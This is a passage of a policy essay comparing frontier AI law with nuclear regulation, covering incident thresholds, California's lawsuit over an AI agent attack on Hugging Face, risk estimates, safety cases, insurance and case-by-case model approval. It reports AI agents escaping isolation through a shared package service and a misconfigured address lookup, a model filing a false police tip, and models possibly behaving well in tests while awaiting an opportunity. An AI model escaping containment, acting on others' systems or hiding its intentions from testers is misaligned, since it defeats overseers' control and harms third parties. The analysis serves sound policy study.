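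The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify under the statutes. Filing a false report is not among the crimes on the states' list, and Haiku may be too small to be a frontier model, in which case California only encourages a report. The tip also did almost no harm. If detectives had believed it and injured an innocent person during a raid, that one injury would have made the incident reportable even though the model had done the same thing, provided that the model counted as a frontier model and its behavior as a loss of control.

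Nuclear reporting rules depend much less on whether a failure happens to cause harm. An American reactor operator must tell the NRC within eight hours about a condition that could have stopped an important safety system from working, even if nobody needed the system that day. An AI law could similarly require companies to report any unauthorized action their systems take on somebody else's computers. Many of the reports would be of little interest, but regulators learn a lot from near misses, and a deadline of days would make it hard for a company to take two months to notice an incident.

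Even when a developer must report an incident, outsiders may not learn of it. California requires disclosure within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, but it exempts ordinary incident reports from its public records law. The state will publish only anonymized summaries, beginning in January 2027.

### The lawsuit California brought instead

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. News reports describe claims under two much older and broader laws, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026), but none under SB 53.

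California law defines a public nuisance, roughly, as something harmful that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Legislators wrote that definition in 1872, and it sets no minimum number of casualties. Boone reports that Bonta argues OpenAI put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices. He also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive, and the unfair competition claim allows civil penalties. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

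SB 53 would have given Bonta weaker grounds for a case than nuisance law does. It prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, but it contains no general duty to prevent an attack. The state would have had to find a false statement or a violation of the framework, whereas a nuisance claim can address the danger itself. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", so lawyers will probably argue about foreseeability without using the definition that legislators wrote for AI.

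The drawback of old, broad laws is that nobody knows what they require until a judge decides. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for the nuisance created by lead paint in houses. Four years later, Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer, saying the state had stretched the law too far. An AI developer could read both decisions and still not know how well it has to isolate its agents.

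### Harm in small amounts

The single-incident requirement leaves out harm that builds up slowly. A model could help swindlers cheat 100,000 people out of $20,000 each. Together they would lose $2 billion, twice the threshold, in 100,000 separate incidents. Or an assistant with 100 million users could give slightly bad medical advice that raised each user's yearly chance of dying by one in a million, which would kill

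100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100 people a year.

Bad medical advice isn't on the list of causes, and no single error kills more than one person. The deaths might go unnoticed, since about a million people in a group that size could die each year anyway.

Nuclear regulators limit slow harm separately from accidents, by capping the yearly radiation dose. The state AI laws have no equivalent. The EU's definition of "systemic risk" comes closer, because it includes foreseeable effects on public health or society that spread at scale, even if they don't happen all at once. But a company only has to assess such effects, and the duty to report still depends on an incident.

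Legislators could add small harms together. Under the main American law against computer crime, prosecutors can already combine several victims' losses over a year to reach one of its thresholds, $5,000. A similar clause could combine the thefts committed by one model. This would work for financial losses, which victims can count, but much less well for the medical assistant, because nobody could say which of its users died of bad advice.

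There is a reasonable argument for leaving slow harms to other laws. Consumer protection agencies, medical regulators and courts already deal with fraud and bad advice, and a catastrophe law that covered every harm from AI would give inspectors less time for the few cases no one else monitors. The argument is weaker when no single agency is responsible for the harm, as might happen if a model slightly worsened millions of decisions across many industries.

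### Short lists and open ones

If a statute lists only a few causes of catastrophic harm, a company knows what to test for. A developer can hire virologists and security experts to test for risks from weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control, but it can't know when it has finished testing for risks to "society as a whole". A short list also limits officials, who can't easily use a law about bioweapons to punish a company for its politics. That limit matters more if the law lets officials block a product.

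The case for an open definition is that people are bad at predicting disasters, as reactor regulators learned at Three Mile Island. The states' list already omits the supervised attack on a hospital and help with conventional explosives. It also omits large-scale manipulation, which developers are supposed to assess under the European code. California's yearly review of definitions won't necessarily fix this, because it covers which models and companies the law applies to, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk".

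How open a definition should be depends on what happens to a company that falls under it. An open definition is worth having when the only consequence is a confidential report, since filing one by mistake wastes just a few hours of the company's work. A mistaken ban could cost billions of dollars, so a company facing one deserves a clear definition and review by a judge. By this reasoning, Anthropic was right to want a short list of grounds for blocking a model, but wrong to insist on imminence. The states' narrow wording is harder to justify because they use it mostly to decide what companies must write down.

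## Whether AI risk can be estimated as reactor risk is

The American state laws on frontier AI define how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but not how high a chance of one the public should accept. A nuclear-style limit would need both, along with a method for showing that a model stays below it. Legislators could require, for example, that a model's chance of contributing to an incident that kills more than 50 people be below one in 10,000 a year. But no developer could calculate that chance, at least not in a way a skeptical regulator should believe.

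### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A limit like this is a risk threshold, because it states both a harm and a tolerated likelihood. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator considers a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

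Lawmakers would also have to choose a unit for measuring AI risk. Reactor-years and flight-hours are natural units for nuclear power and aviation, but a limit per AI model would let a company halve its apparent risk by dividing its customers between two models.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do but not how likely anyone is to get hurt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the companies' policies, scores one company 10 percent on stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because its thresholds don't include probabilities. One of those thresholds is a model that provides "expert-level guidance which increases the accessibility or severity of bioweapon development". A model could meet this threshold and still add little risk if hardly anyone who wants such a weapon can get access to the model.

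Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds. Risk thresholds put different dangers in the same units, so a company can't be strict about viruses and lax about hacking without noticing. The company also commits to a limit before it knows the result. The main drawback is that somebody has to estimate the risk, and a company that must cancel a launch if the estimate is 1.1 in 10,000 has a strong incentive to calculate 0.9. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability tests when deciding whether to release a model.

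Here is how that could work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the formula

risk = attacks attempted per year × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per success.

Suppose a government will tolerate one extra successful biological attack per thousand years because of AI, and believes that somebody makes a serious attempt every two years. The model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by

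0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002,

or 0.2 percentage points. The capability threshold is the test performance at which experts expect an increase of that size. But if there are really five attempts a year, the allowance shrinks to 0.02 points. Nobody knows the true number, because people who try to make biological weapons don't announce it, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* assigns no value to either the number of attacks or the harm in its biological example. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a risk threshold should be specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources reach the same verdict. Two teams whose guesses about attackers differ tenfold won't.

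Measuring the increase would be just as hard. A trial would need more than 40,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 1 to 1.2 percent, while Hong and colleagues had 153 participants in total.

### The inputs of a risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates a reactor's risk using a list of events that could trigger an accident, the failure rates of safety systems, and a design that stays the same during the analysis. For AI, each of these inputs is missing or much weaker.

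The list of triggering events is the least complete part of an AI risk estimate. A reactor can lose its cooling in many ways, but they all involve pipes, pumps, power or people at a known plant. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, lists AI's adaptability to new contexts and its inscrutability among the main obstacles. Assessors using its method search systematically through a model's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. They then assign broad bands of risk and record their assumptions. This finds hazards better than starting from the well-known ones, but it can't show that the list is complete.

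*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this and related problems. It concludes that many current estimates may be lower bounds, because each covers only a few of the ways things could go wrong. A lower bound can help a government choose between defenses, but it is no use for a license, because a regulator wants to know that the risk is below some level.

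A failure rate measured in testing is a less reliable guide for an AI filter than for a reactor pump. A developer can run a filter for dangerous requests on millions of examples, while a utility can test a pump only a few hundred times. But the pump will operate in roughly the conditions of the test, whereas the filter will face people who know how it was tested and can use that knowledge to get past it. Records of past incidents don't solve this problem. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part, and that as more criminals use AI, researchers will lose the AI-free baseline they need for comparison.

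### When one flaw defeats several safeguards

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's version of defense in depth. It has four layers, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026): training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring.

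Suppose that two of these layers each miss one serious attempt in 100. By the same calculation as for a reactor's two backup cooling systems, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both if the misses are independent, and about one in 1,000 if one miss in ten has a cause that defeats both layers. Shared causes are plausible in AI because a company may build its filter and its monitor from the same model and train them on the same examples, so that a request in an obscure code gets past both.

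The example reactor lost its normal cooling once in a hundred years. A popular AI service faces its triggering events all day. If it handles 100 million requests a day and one in a million is a serious attempt to do harm, that makes 36,500 attempts a year, and the number that succeed in getting an answer is

36,500 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 4 a year with independent misses

36,500 × 10⁻³ ≈ 37 a year with the shared cause.

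Most of those answers would not lead to a weapon, because building one takes much more than a dangerous answer. Still, that difficulty would be the last safeguard a hundred times a day, and no reactor has to rely on its last safeguard that often.

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, two barriers failed through a shared cause. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's agents made their message board by writing files to an internal service that supplied software packages, and they reached the internet through the same service. One barrier was supposed to separate the agents from each other and the other to contain them all, but both depended on that service, much as Fukushima's backups were all on the same coastline.

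OpenAI had another breach on September 20, when an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured system for looking up internet addresses. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for two and a half hours. The company then added two layers of blocks that it describes as independent. Nuclear engineers compile failure rates from records like these. One incident is too few to estimate a rate, so it would help if every developer kept and published such records.

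Identical copies make the problem worse. Suppose that 100 companies use the same model, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing badly in a year. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year whether or not the copies fail for the same reason. If the reasons are unrelated, the failures will nearly always come one at a time. If there is one shared flaw, nothing happens in most years, and then about once in a thousand years all 100 companies are hit together. Reactors of one design share flaws too, but each still needs its own burst pipe, whereas 100 copies of a model can all receive the same malicious message in one afternoon. (The developer of a closed model can also repair every copy in one afternoon, which no reactor vendor can do.)

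### Attackers and later changes

Unlike pump failures, attacks on an AI service are deliberate. Attackers keep trying until something works, and may then post the trick online. If all the attackers in the example learned a trick that beat both layers, the number of successes would rise from 37 a year towards 36,500. A measured failure rate reflects only the attacks known when it was measured.

Nuclear regulators have not solved this problem with PRA either. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1986 safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. Instead, it describes the attackers that a plant must repel and tests the guards with mock assaults. An AI regulator could similarly specify an attacking team's skills, budget and time, and require a model's safeguards to withstand that team. The result would be a pass or fail rather than a probability, but a developer could produce it.

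The assessment also applies only while the design stays fixed. An American reactor operator needs the NRC's approval for a change that would increase the frequency of accidents more than minimally. A released AI model gets new tools, better prompts and further training, often from people the developer doesn't know. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests allowing for these changes in advance. In its example, the developer includes a margin for the capabilities the model will gain from a year of better prompts and tools, plus some additional training, and must prepare a new assessment once improvements exceed that margin. This could work for a model kept on the developer's own computers, but if the weights are public, people can keep using the model after the assessment expires.

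### First attempts at numbers

Researchers have started building quantitative models anyway, mostly for cyberattacks, where there is at least some history. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray and colleagues, has six steps:

1. Choose specific scenarios, such as a certain kind of criminal attacking a certain kind of target.
2. Break each one into the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage.
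3. Estimate these for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Pick measurable indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each number.
6. Run a computer simulation that draws repeatedly from the experts' ranges, to get a distribution for the total risk.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios. For one scenario, nine security experts made estimates in a Delphi study, in which experts see the group's answers and revise their own. To produce more estimates, the researchers used language models in place of experts and asked one human expert to look for implausible values.

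Jackson and colleagues report that AI increased risk across the types of attack, but for different reasons. In some scenarios AI gave attackers new abilities, while in others it let them attack more often or let less skilled people take part. The reason matters because a bank facing more attacks of the usual quality needs different defenses from one facing better attacks. The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size, because language models supplied many of the risk estimates, and Jackson and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that such estimates are accurate in absolute terms.

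The uncertainty in a model like this can be enormous. Suppose that an attack has six stages, each with a 10 percent chance of success, so that the whole attack succeeds one time in a million. Suppose also that each 10 percent could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the six errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by a factor of about 3^√6 ≈ 15 either way. If the experts were too optimistic or too pessimistic about everything at once, the factor is

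3⁶ = 729,

and the chance of success could be anywhere from about 1 in 700 million to 1 in 1,400. Most current risk models assume independence. Jackson and colleagues call this rarely justified, because a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Correcting the assumption is a lot of work, since ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be related.

An alternative is the Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability for every combination. It handles related inputs properly and can include the defenders. But a yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, and someone has to estimate each one.

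Experiments would narrow the ranges slowly. Hong and colleagues' trial estimates only one input to one scenario. That estimate has a wide range, and it applies to models that are now out of date.

### What early reactor studies got right

Defenders of these models can reply that reactor risk assessment started out badly too. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study came out before any large commercial reactor had melted down, and it filled gaps in its data with expert judgement. It still drew attention to the kind of accident that later happened at Three Mile Island. Jackson and colleagues cite the study as an inspiration.

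The study estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Since then, the worldwide rate has been about 1 in 4,000, five times higher. The comparison is crude because the study covered American designs of the 1970s, while the worldwide rate covers every kind of reactor built. Estimating the risk from AI to within even a factor of five would be a major achievement today.

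A risk model can also be useful when its total is wrong. Estimates of the expected damage from biological attacks might differ a hundredfold between two risk models, yet both could show that screening DNA orders would prevent more of it than adding another filter to a chatbot. This is a good reason to require developers to model risk, but a much weaker one for licensing AI models by the result. Reactor analysts had records of how often valves stick and a physical theory of what happens to hot fuel, and the NRC still wouldn't use their numbers as licensing requirements.

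### Safety cases for AI

The British approach to nuclear safety may be easier to adapt, because a safety case can include numbers without consisting of them. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case for AI into four parts, and sketch an example:

- The scope says what the case covers, such as a model that anyone with a free account can use through the developer's servers, with a monitor watching for misuse.
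- The objective says what "safe enough" means. In the example, the yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million.
- The argument explains why the objective has been met. Here it is that the model couldn't cause such an event even if it tried, because it falls short of certain dangerous capabilities.
- The evidence consists of test results, reports from outside experts and forecasts of how much users could improve the model.

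Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, which is also where nuclear law puts the burden of proof.

There is no agreement about the objective. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) give 0.1 percent per deployment as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. For a deployment lasting a year, that is 10,000 times more lenient than Buhl and colleagues' figure. Both numbers are only illustrations, but two reactor engineers would be unlikely to choose examples so far apart.

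Clymer and colleagues sort arguments that a model is safe into four kinds. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these in order as models improve. Anthropic can no longer argue inability for known biological weapons, because it treats its recent models as able to help make them.

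The argument that a model is safe because it behaves well is much harder to support. A model might behave well in tests because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave, in which case more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. Clymer and colleagues think ruling this out will probably take fundamental research advances. They rated sixteen sample arguments for practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

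OpenAI has gone furthest in publicly adopting the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to 日本時事新聞, the November policy requires a model to pass one safety review before staff can use it for ordinary work and another before public release. Reviewers consider the safeguards as well as the model, and the company may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

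OpenAI says it can't yet rely on good behavior alone for models still in training, so it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is an argument from control. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. If that system fails, the frontier research models stop too, much as the control rods in many reactors drop into the core when the power goes out.

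The obvious weakness is that OpenAI both writes the case and decides whether it is good enough, with oversight from its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, whereas a British nuclear operator has to convince a regulator. Even then, there is little empirical evidence in any industry about how well safety cases work, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still describe the debate over safety cases for frontier AI as nascent and want to rethink its foundations.

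### Using an incomplete case

A more serious objection is that nobody can write a full safety case for a much stronger model because, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, researchers don't yet know how to reliably assure the safety of systems with significantly more dangerous capabilities. A law that required a complete case would therefore ban those systems until the science improved. People who think such systems could kill millions may find that reasonable, and the NRC treated Oklo the same way. But legislators who vote for such a ban should say openly that it is one.

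A regulator can still use an incomplete safety case by approving only what the evidence supports. A developer might be able to show that a model is safe enough for 500 vetted laboratories to use on monitored servers for six months. That would justify a license for those laboratories and no one else, and it wouldn't justify publishing the model's weights. The regulator could also require the developer to list the claims it can't support, and refuse to widen the license until it can support them.

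Outsiders can test the argument as well. Clymer and colleagues suggest reviewing a "risk case" against the system alongside the developer's case for it, a bit like a trial, and having auditors revoke approval if new evidence undermines the developer's argument. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a plan for a government AI project, assigns the estimation of catastrophic risk to a team separate from the people managing it. These measures would take much less work than a full proof of safety, and they would make it harder for a company to persuade itself that its system is safe.

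### Insurance instead of an exact estimate

Nuclear law also makes companies pay for risk without requiring a regulator to calculate it first. Under the Price-Anderson system, the operator's private insurance pays the first $500 million in damages. If an accident exceeds that amount, the owner of each large reactor owes up to about $166 million. The system covers anyone legally responsible for the accident, so the money is available whether the operator, the builder or a parts manufacturer is at fault.

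The government backstop is weaker than people often assume. In 1957 the government promised up to $500 million on top of the private insurance, but the industry's pool later replaced that promise for large reactors. If losses exceed the pool, Congress has committed to doing what is necessary to compensate the public, but a future Congress would decide the amount.

The blogger aashishreddy argues that operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants on the industry's behalf, partly because they share the cost of accidents. The institute has real power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) mentions a case in which it got a utility's top executives fired by sending warnings the utility had ignored to the board and the NRC.

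Trout wants a similar system for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the model's developer would be liable, even if it had been careful, and its liability would be capped. Insurance would be compulsory.

The argument for making insurance compulsory is that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. An insurer that had to cover all the damage would base its premium on the full $100 million. Trout adds that the leading companies are probably the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a large annual premium is harder to ignore than a possible disaster.

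The standard objection is that insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a base rate. aashishreddy raises it and adds that AI systems change quickly and that it is hard to prove a model caused an attack when several people acted in between. Trout replies that nuclear insurers didn't have enough data on disasters either. They modeled the causes of accidents, sent their own engineers to inspect plants, and pooled their money so that no competitors could undercut them.

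This is a good answer for inspections, because an insurer can see that a company has poor security without knowing the probability of a disaster. It is less convincing for modeling, which needs the same inputs as a PRA. An insurer can charge extra for uncertainty, but nobody could tell whether the premium was ten times too high or too low. The pool would also be small. If five developers had to raise $16 billion, each would owe $3.2 billion. A technique that broke one company's safeguards might well break the others' in the same week. Trout would turn to the government for losses too large for any insurer.

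Insurance also has the problem of definitions. Under the Price-Anderson system, companies give up most of their legal defenses against victims' claims when an accident is classed as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The NRC decided that Three Mile Island, the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, did not qualify because too little radiation had escaped and too little damage had occurred outside the plant.

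## How laws cope with definitions that go out of date

The NRC judged Three Mile Island against written criteria, one of which is $5 million of damage outside the plant. Regulators chose that figure in the 1960s, and inflation has since cut its value by almost 90%, so a much smaller accident could now meet it. Numbers in AI law go out of date faster and for less familiar reasons. Lawmakers have responded by letting officials revise definitions, making developers write their own definitions, and having officials judge each new model.

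### Rules and standards

A number in a statute is a rule, and its main advantage is that people can tell in advance whether they are complying. A standard such as "reasonable" lasts longer because judges can apply it to machines that legislators never imagined, but nobody can be sure what it requires until a judge has ruled.

Montana has tried both a general standard and a numerical limit for speed on its highways. From the end of 1995, it had no numerical daytime limit, and drivers only had to keep to a speed that was "reasonable and proper" for the conditions. A driver convicted for doing 85 miles per hour appealed, and in 1998 the state's supreme court threw out the conviction because the wording was too vague for drivers to know what it forbade. Legislators set a limit of 75 the next year.

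The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule is worth writing if enough cases will come up. If the rule can also expire, it pays for itself only when

cases per year × years the rule lasts × saving per case > cost of writing it.

Suppose a good numerical definition of a dangerous model costs $20 million in research and hearings to develop, and saves $500,000 in legal and expert fees each time someone applies it. It breaks even after 40 uses. If companies release 15 frontier models a year and the definition lasts two years, it gets only 30 uses. A definition that lasted as long as Congress's list of nuclear materials would save far more than it cost.

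On this reasoning, frontier AI is a fairly good candidate for standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, few enough for officials to look at one by one. But this reasoning leaves out the harm that could result if a developer guesses wrong about what a standard requires, which could be very large if the model is dangerous.

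Some legislators prefer standards. A bill published in July 2026 by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would define a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. This definition would still work if somebody found a way to train a dangerous model on a laptop. But a developer can't apply it before training, and "could be modified" might cover many models, since fine-tuning is cheap. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also wanted another standard, a "duty of care" for AI companies, which usually means doing what a careful company would do in the same position.

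President Biden's 2023 executive order combined the two approaches. Its definition was worded almost the same as Warner's, and it told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions based on that definition and update them regularly. The figure of 10²⁶ operations applied only until the department set those conditions, which it still hadn't done when President Trump revoked the order fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three states have since put the same figure into law.

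### Reactors that don't use water

Nuclear regulators had the same trouble with their own detailed rules. They wrote them around light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that Parts 50 and 52 are largely tailored to these plants and that many newer designs don't fit the rules neatly.

One rule, for example, requires emergency cooling that keeps the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit in an accident. Some molten-salt reactors have no such tubes, because the fuel circulates as part of a hot liquid. "Core damage" doesn't mean much in these reactors either, since the fuel is already molten, so the benchmark of one core damage accident in 10,000 years doesn't apply.

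Companies with unusual designs could ask for exemptions from rules that made no sense for them. The process was slow, but it did work. In December 2023 the NRC let Kairos Power build a test reactor in Tennessee cooled by molten salt. But a company that has to argue for each exemption loses the certainty that rules are supposed to provide and can't predict its costs.

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law in January 2019, therefore directed the NRC to write a framework for any reactor technology. The staff sent the commissioners a draft in March 2023. The commissioners ordered changes a year later and published a proposed rule in October 2024. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), they affirmed the final version, known as Part 53, on March 25, 2026. It took effect on April 29.

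This was quick by nuclear standards. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) notes that the agency finished more than a year before its end-of-2027 deadline, and Marshall and Camacho (2026), in *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors*, call the rule the first rewrite of the licensing rules in three decades. It still took seven years from the 2019 law, which came a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that had trouble keeping a short story consistent.

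Part 53 is optional, and applicants can still use the older routes. It is "performance-based", which means the NRC states the result it wants and the applicant shows how the design achieves it. The NRC's staff originally wanted to turn the 1986 numerical health goals into requirements. In 2024 the commissioners had them removed and proposed that applicants choose their own overall risk measures, which the NRC would accept or refuse. That makes the framework less likely to go out of date, but it gives the NRC and the applicant more to argue about in each application.

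Part 53 is meant to cover any technology, but it leaves out fusion, which the NRC is handling in a separate rulemaking (PolicyRisk, 2026). It may also change soon, since, according to K&L Gates, it arrived during a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations that Trump ordered in 2025.

### Letting officials change the number

European legislators expected the threshold of 10²⁵ operations to become outdated, so they gave the European Commission the power to amend it without a new Act. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and can be renewed.

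That clause gives better algorithms and more efficient chips as examples, but the first is a reason to lower the threshold and the second is a reason to raise it.

If the Commission wanted the threshold to mark the same level of ability for all five years, it would have to keep lowering it. At one halving every 8 to 13 months, the range that researchers have estimated, it would need to divide the number by between

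2^(60/13) ≈ 25 and 2^(60/8) ≈ 180,

which gives a threshold somewhere between 4 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²² operations. A great many companies could cross that. If the Commission wanted to cover only the leading models, it would have to raise the number, and some models that worried it in 2024 would drop out. Legislators didn't clearly say which they had in mind. More than two years after the Act came into force, the threshold is still 10²⁵.

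Meanwhile the Commission can designate a model below the threshold using criteria listed in an annex, including the model's test results, autonomy, access to tools and reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model. This is a sensible backstop because it pairs a rule that developers can plan around with a standard for the cases the rule misses, although officials have to notice a model before they can designate it.

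California's officials have less power than Europe's to change definitions. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature would have to pass a bill to adopt its recommendations. Legislators were clear that the definition should apply to models at the frontier. The drawback is that an updated definition could exclude a model able to help with a virus, even as that model becomes easier to obtain.

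Regulators can also easily neglect their power to revise definitions. The NRC's power to add materials to the list of special nuclear material went unused for almost seventy years, which did no harm because no additions were needed. But AI changes so quickly that definitions left alone for seven years would no longer fit the technology. Officials still have little incentive to revise them, because any change puts new duties on some company, which can hire lawyers to fight it, and hardly anyone will thank the officials for making it. In 2022 Congress left a cybersecurity agency to define which hacks the operators of critical infrastructure must report. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the law still lacked a settled definition four years after it passed.

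### Letting developers write their own thresholds

The three states with frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem by leaving the capability thresholds to the companies. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They must review the framework every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30days. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

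*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's John Bailey defends this approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on published frameworks, even as American politics has turned against regulation.

The argument for them is mostly about speed and knowledge. The people who built a model usually know the most about it, and they can rewrite a threshold in an afternoon. The state doesn't have to predict which test will matter in two years. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which favors independent verification of AI, argued against fixed rules in comments carried by Capitol Releases: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work."

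Critics call this self-regulation. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked for a law under which the government, "not AI companies", sets binding safety standards. In Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies "write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies.

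A less obvious weakness of a law like SB 53 is that it rewards vague promises. Suppose one developer writes that it will not release a model that scores above 80 percent on a particular virology test without extra safeguards. The attorney general can check the score and sue if the developer breaks that promise. If a second developer promises only "appropriate" safeguards for "significant" capabilities, the attorney general has very little basis for a lawsuit. The first developer's promise is more useful to the public but carries more legal risk, so over time its lawyers will presumably advise it to make vaguer ones.

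The 30-day clause is also weak. Read literally, it would let a company relax a threshold, release a model that the old threshold would have blocked, and publish its reasons almost a month later.

Still, "self-regulation" isn't quite a fair description. Anyone can read and compare the frameworks, and a company that breaks its own can be fined. British nuclear operators also write their own safety cases, and the NRC was willing to let applicants propose their own measures of risk under Part 53. The important difference is that a nuclear regulator can reject what the company has written. California could answer most of the criticism by requiring the state to approve each framework, although officials would then need a standard for judging which frameworks are good enough.

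### Approval by officials in 2026

The federal government spent the second half of 2026 doing something close to licensing AI without a licensing law. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Just Security, a site that covers national security law, points out that both of the order's key provisions use the word "voluntary" and that the order disclaims mandatory licensing.

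On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew its two most powerful models for all users, presumably because it had no quick way to check users' nationality. The models came back on July 1.

RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed, on June 26, that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. The company objected to making such a process "the long-term default". The models were cleared for wider release in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

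Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the OpenAI case settled whether the government had singled out Anthropic or was adopting a general policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says events confirmed its author's prediction that the order would amount to involuntary preapproval. In October, Lawfare, a national security law site, described the result as a "de facto" licensing system with many open questions.

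The main advantage of case-by-case review is speed. Officials acted on Fable 5 in the same month that Anthropic released it, when none of the bills now before Congress had been introduced. They also didn't need to define a frontier model or a dangerous capability first. If a model had an alarming ability that no statute mentioned, case-by-case review might be the only way to catch it.

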